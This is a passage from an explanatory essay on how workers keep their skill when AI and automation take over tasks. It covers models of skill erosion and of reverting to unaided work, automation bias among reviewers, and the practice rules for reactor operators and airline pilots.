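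The same tests can reveal automation bias. If reviewers have a *d′*² of 2.71 on their own and the medium checker has 6.25, together they should reach 8.96. If they reach only 7, they are almost 2 units short. The reviewers may be deferring to the checker when they know better, or the two may be relying on the same evidence. Regularly testing the checker on new cases could also reveal a loss of accuracy before anyone declares an outage.

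An organisation that counts its reviewers still needs to test them. Gan and Gan give the example of the machine learning conference ICLR, whose list of reviewers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Submissions rose by 60 percent, but the number of area chairs, who reconcile the reviewers' reports and help make decisions, rose by only 32 percent. A conference can therefore have plenty of reviewers and still be short of people to resolve their disagreements.

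### Skill as an investment

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, also treat unaided skill as something a company pays for now in case it needs that skill later. They distinguish an AI system's capability (how well it performs when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). In their basic model, with a single employer, greater future reliability reduces the company's reason to maintain skill, but greater capability doesn't, because a worker who steps in when the AI fails is just as useful however well the AI performed when it was working.

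Gan and Gan reach a different conclusion about capability because the reviewers in their model also catch errors while the checker works. Which model fits depends on the job. A plant operator who only watches a reliable controller is closer to the worker in Singh and colleagues' model, while a programmer who reviews code alongside a checker is closer to Gan and Gan's reviewer.

Singh and colleagues also derive a formula for how much of the work a person must do to stay in practice. On a scale from 0 (leaving everything to the AI) to 1 (full involvement), skill holds steady at *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*), where *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *γ* is the rate at which skill fades and *φ* is the rate of learning. With their illustrative values of 0.3 for *γ* and 0.5 for *φ*, a worker needs an involvement of 0.57 if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and 0.92 if it fails 5 percent of the time. In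 this mathematical version of Bainbridge's "final irony", a more reliable system has to leave people more of the routine work to keep their skill constant, because they get less practice from its failures.

In the single-employer model, the company chooses a skill level that is good enough for a fallback and involves the least skilled workers most, to bring them up to it. Making anyone much better than that isn't worthwhile for the company. This result depends partly on how skill fades. Singh and colleagues assume that people lose more skill the further they are below the AI's level, and that anyone at or above that level loses none. Gan and Gan assume that people lose a fixed share of their skill, so experts lose the most. These assumptions can't both be right about the same task, and an employer who adopts the wrong one may give practice to the wrong people.

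Workers can also take their skill to another employer. Singh and colleagues show that this possibility leads employers to invest less in practice if workers pay little attention to what a job will teach them. If workers care a lot about learning, employers may compete by offering more practice, but they may offer the most to people who are already nearly as good as the AI and the least to beginners. A rule requiring every employer to provide practice would help in the first case, because no company could save money by leaving the training to its rivals.

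### Can people go back to working without AI?

A company that stops working without AI may assume that it can start again if the AI disappoints. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models when a population could do so. Each person in the model works either with AI or without it, and people tend to copy others who are doing better. Work done with AI has a fixed value, while the value of unaided work equals the person's skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and fades towards 0 with reliance on AI.

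Experts have a skill of 1, so a population of experts adopts AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Going back is much harder, because somebody who gives up AI after relying on it for years starts with almost no skill, and few people will copy them until they have regained it. With Lambiotte's standard settings, a population that relies on AI returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, people continue with whichever way of working is already established.

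A temporary advantage can therefore have permanent effects. In one set of simulations, people also occasionally tried the other way of working at random. AI-assisted work was worth 0.6, and most people worked without AI. Lambiotte then temporarily doubled that value to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. The population always went back to unaided work after an increase lasting 15 units of time, but after one lasting 17 it kept relying on AI for the rest of the simulation, although experts working alone would have produced more. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

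The faster people lose a skill, the more easily they become dependent on automation, but whether they can return to unaided work at all depends on how fast they relearn it. Lambiotte suggests training for those who go back, because this would speed up relearning.

Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so the four months are only an illustration. The people in the model copy whoever is doing well now and never plan ahead. That may be a fair description of a profession in which thousands of people choose their own tools, but a hospital can schedule practice. Being unable to go back also matters only if the AI gets worse, costs more or becomes unavailable, because most people will have no reason to return if it remains better than the experts.

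Some skills may also come back quickly, as in the 1958 experiment where people regained control of a model aeroplane in about 15 minutes. An employer could test this by having a few volunteers work without the AI and timing how long they take to regain their skills.

### What reactor operators and pilots have to do

Some regulators already require people to stay in practice. The table summarises two sets of US rules as of July 2026, from *Operators' Licenses* and *Pilot qualification* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

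| | Operators of nuclear power reactors | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recent work | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft within 90 days |
| What they must do if they fall short | 40 hours of shift work under supervision, including a full tour of the plant | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure |

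The shift requirement alone would not preserve much manual skill, because an operator can meet it by watching displays for seven quiet shifts. It is more useful for keeping operators familiar with the plant's current state. Annual testing and practice address skill more directly. Operators must pass an operating test, and the standard training programme also requires them to practise for specified events, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, which they can do on a simulator.

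Every two years the programme includes a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Handling it requires the kind of takeover that worried Bainbridge. But senior operators get credit for directing these exercises, so they may go for years without moving the controls themselves. A plant can also design a different programme if the regulator approves it.

The pilots' rule is narrower. It lets them use automation for the three landings and make all of them in an approved simulator. It also doesn't cover navigation without the flight computer, the skill that the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had lost. Pilots have to meet other training and testing requirements too, but Ebbatson found that they could pass their annual check and still be weak at flying by hand.

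The Federal Aviation Administration addressed that weakness in *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), which advised flying by hand more often. It suggested practising when the workload is low, or outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. It also warned that pilots on flights with extra crew might get less practice than others. This advice is sensible, but pilots would still need a simulator to prepare for a failure at cruising altitude like the one on Air France 447.

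The advice was voluntary, so airlines did not have to change anything. The European regulator issued similar advice the same year and stated that its recommendations were not mandatory (EASA, 2013).

The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2016 audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, cites the FAA's estimate that pilots use automation for 90 percent of flight time. AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills* quotes the audit's finding that the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying by hand more than before. 50SkyShades' *FAA failing to ensure airline pilots retain flying skills, report shows* reports that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged hand flying in normal conditions.

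Nine airlines are too few to show how common that policy was. The missing records are a more serious problem, because without them neither the FAA nor anyone else could tell whether the advice had worked. If the agency had asked airlines to report how many approaches each pilot flew by hand, it could have compared those numbers with the pilots' results in simulator tests.

The reactor rules are the better model for other industries because they combine regular work, an annual test and a supervised return for people who have fallen out of practice. Gan and Gan suggest the same three elements for people who check automated work, but would base the minimum amount of practice on how many errors those people must catch. This would be better than requiring seven shifts or three landings, since neither number is tied to a stated level of performance. But it would be much harder to enforce, because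 an inspector can count shifts in a few minutes but would need hundreds of test cases to measure *d′*.

### When little human skill is enough

An organisation needs less unaided skill if something else can protect people during an outage. For the company, a backup checker as good as the medium one would supply 6.25 of the 8.31 units required, leaving 2.06 for the reviewers. The backup has to keep working when the main checker fails, and it must not make the same mistakes. For example, two AI models that rely on the same incorrect reference document may both approve the same faulty change.

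The company can also accept more false alarms for a while. If reviewers flag 20 percent of sound changes instead of 5 percent, they need only 4.26 units of skill to catch 90 percent of errors. The company with the strong checker would catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5 percent. But it would have to delay or recheck 200 of every 1,000 sound changes instead of 50, which is tolerable for a week if the changes aren't urgent.

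An organisation may need even less unaided skill for work it can stop altogether until the software is back. A software company can usually postpone a new feature until the checker is back, so it needs almost no reserve for that work. It can't safely postpone urgent security repairs, so it might keep a small, well-practised team for them. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy if the software is down for a day. But if the software is down for months, the delay could allow a cancer to grow, and patients may be better off with an unaided doctor than with no examination.

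Nuclear regulation now includes a category for plants that don't depend on human action for safety. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, operators of these plants follow different rules from operators of other plants licensed under the same part of the code. To qualify, a plant must meet its safety criteria without relying on anyone to respond to an accident. Likely human errors must not be able to disable its safety features, and equipment failures must not create a need for manual operation.

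This follows Bainbridge's advice that a plant should shut itself down if it can do so safely. It is also a much stricter test than whether a system has a good record. The heat exchanger in the chemical plant could have run for ten years without a fault and still needed an operator who knew how far to turn the valve.
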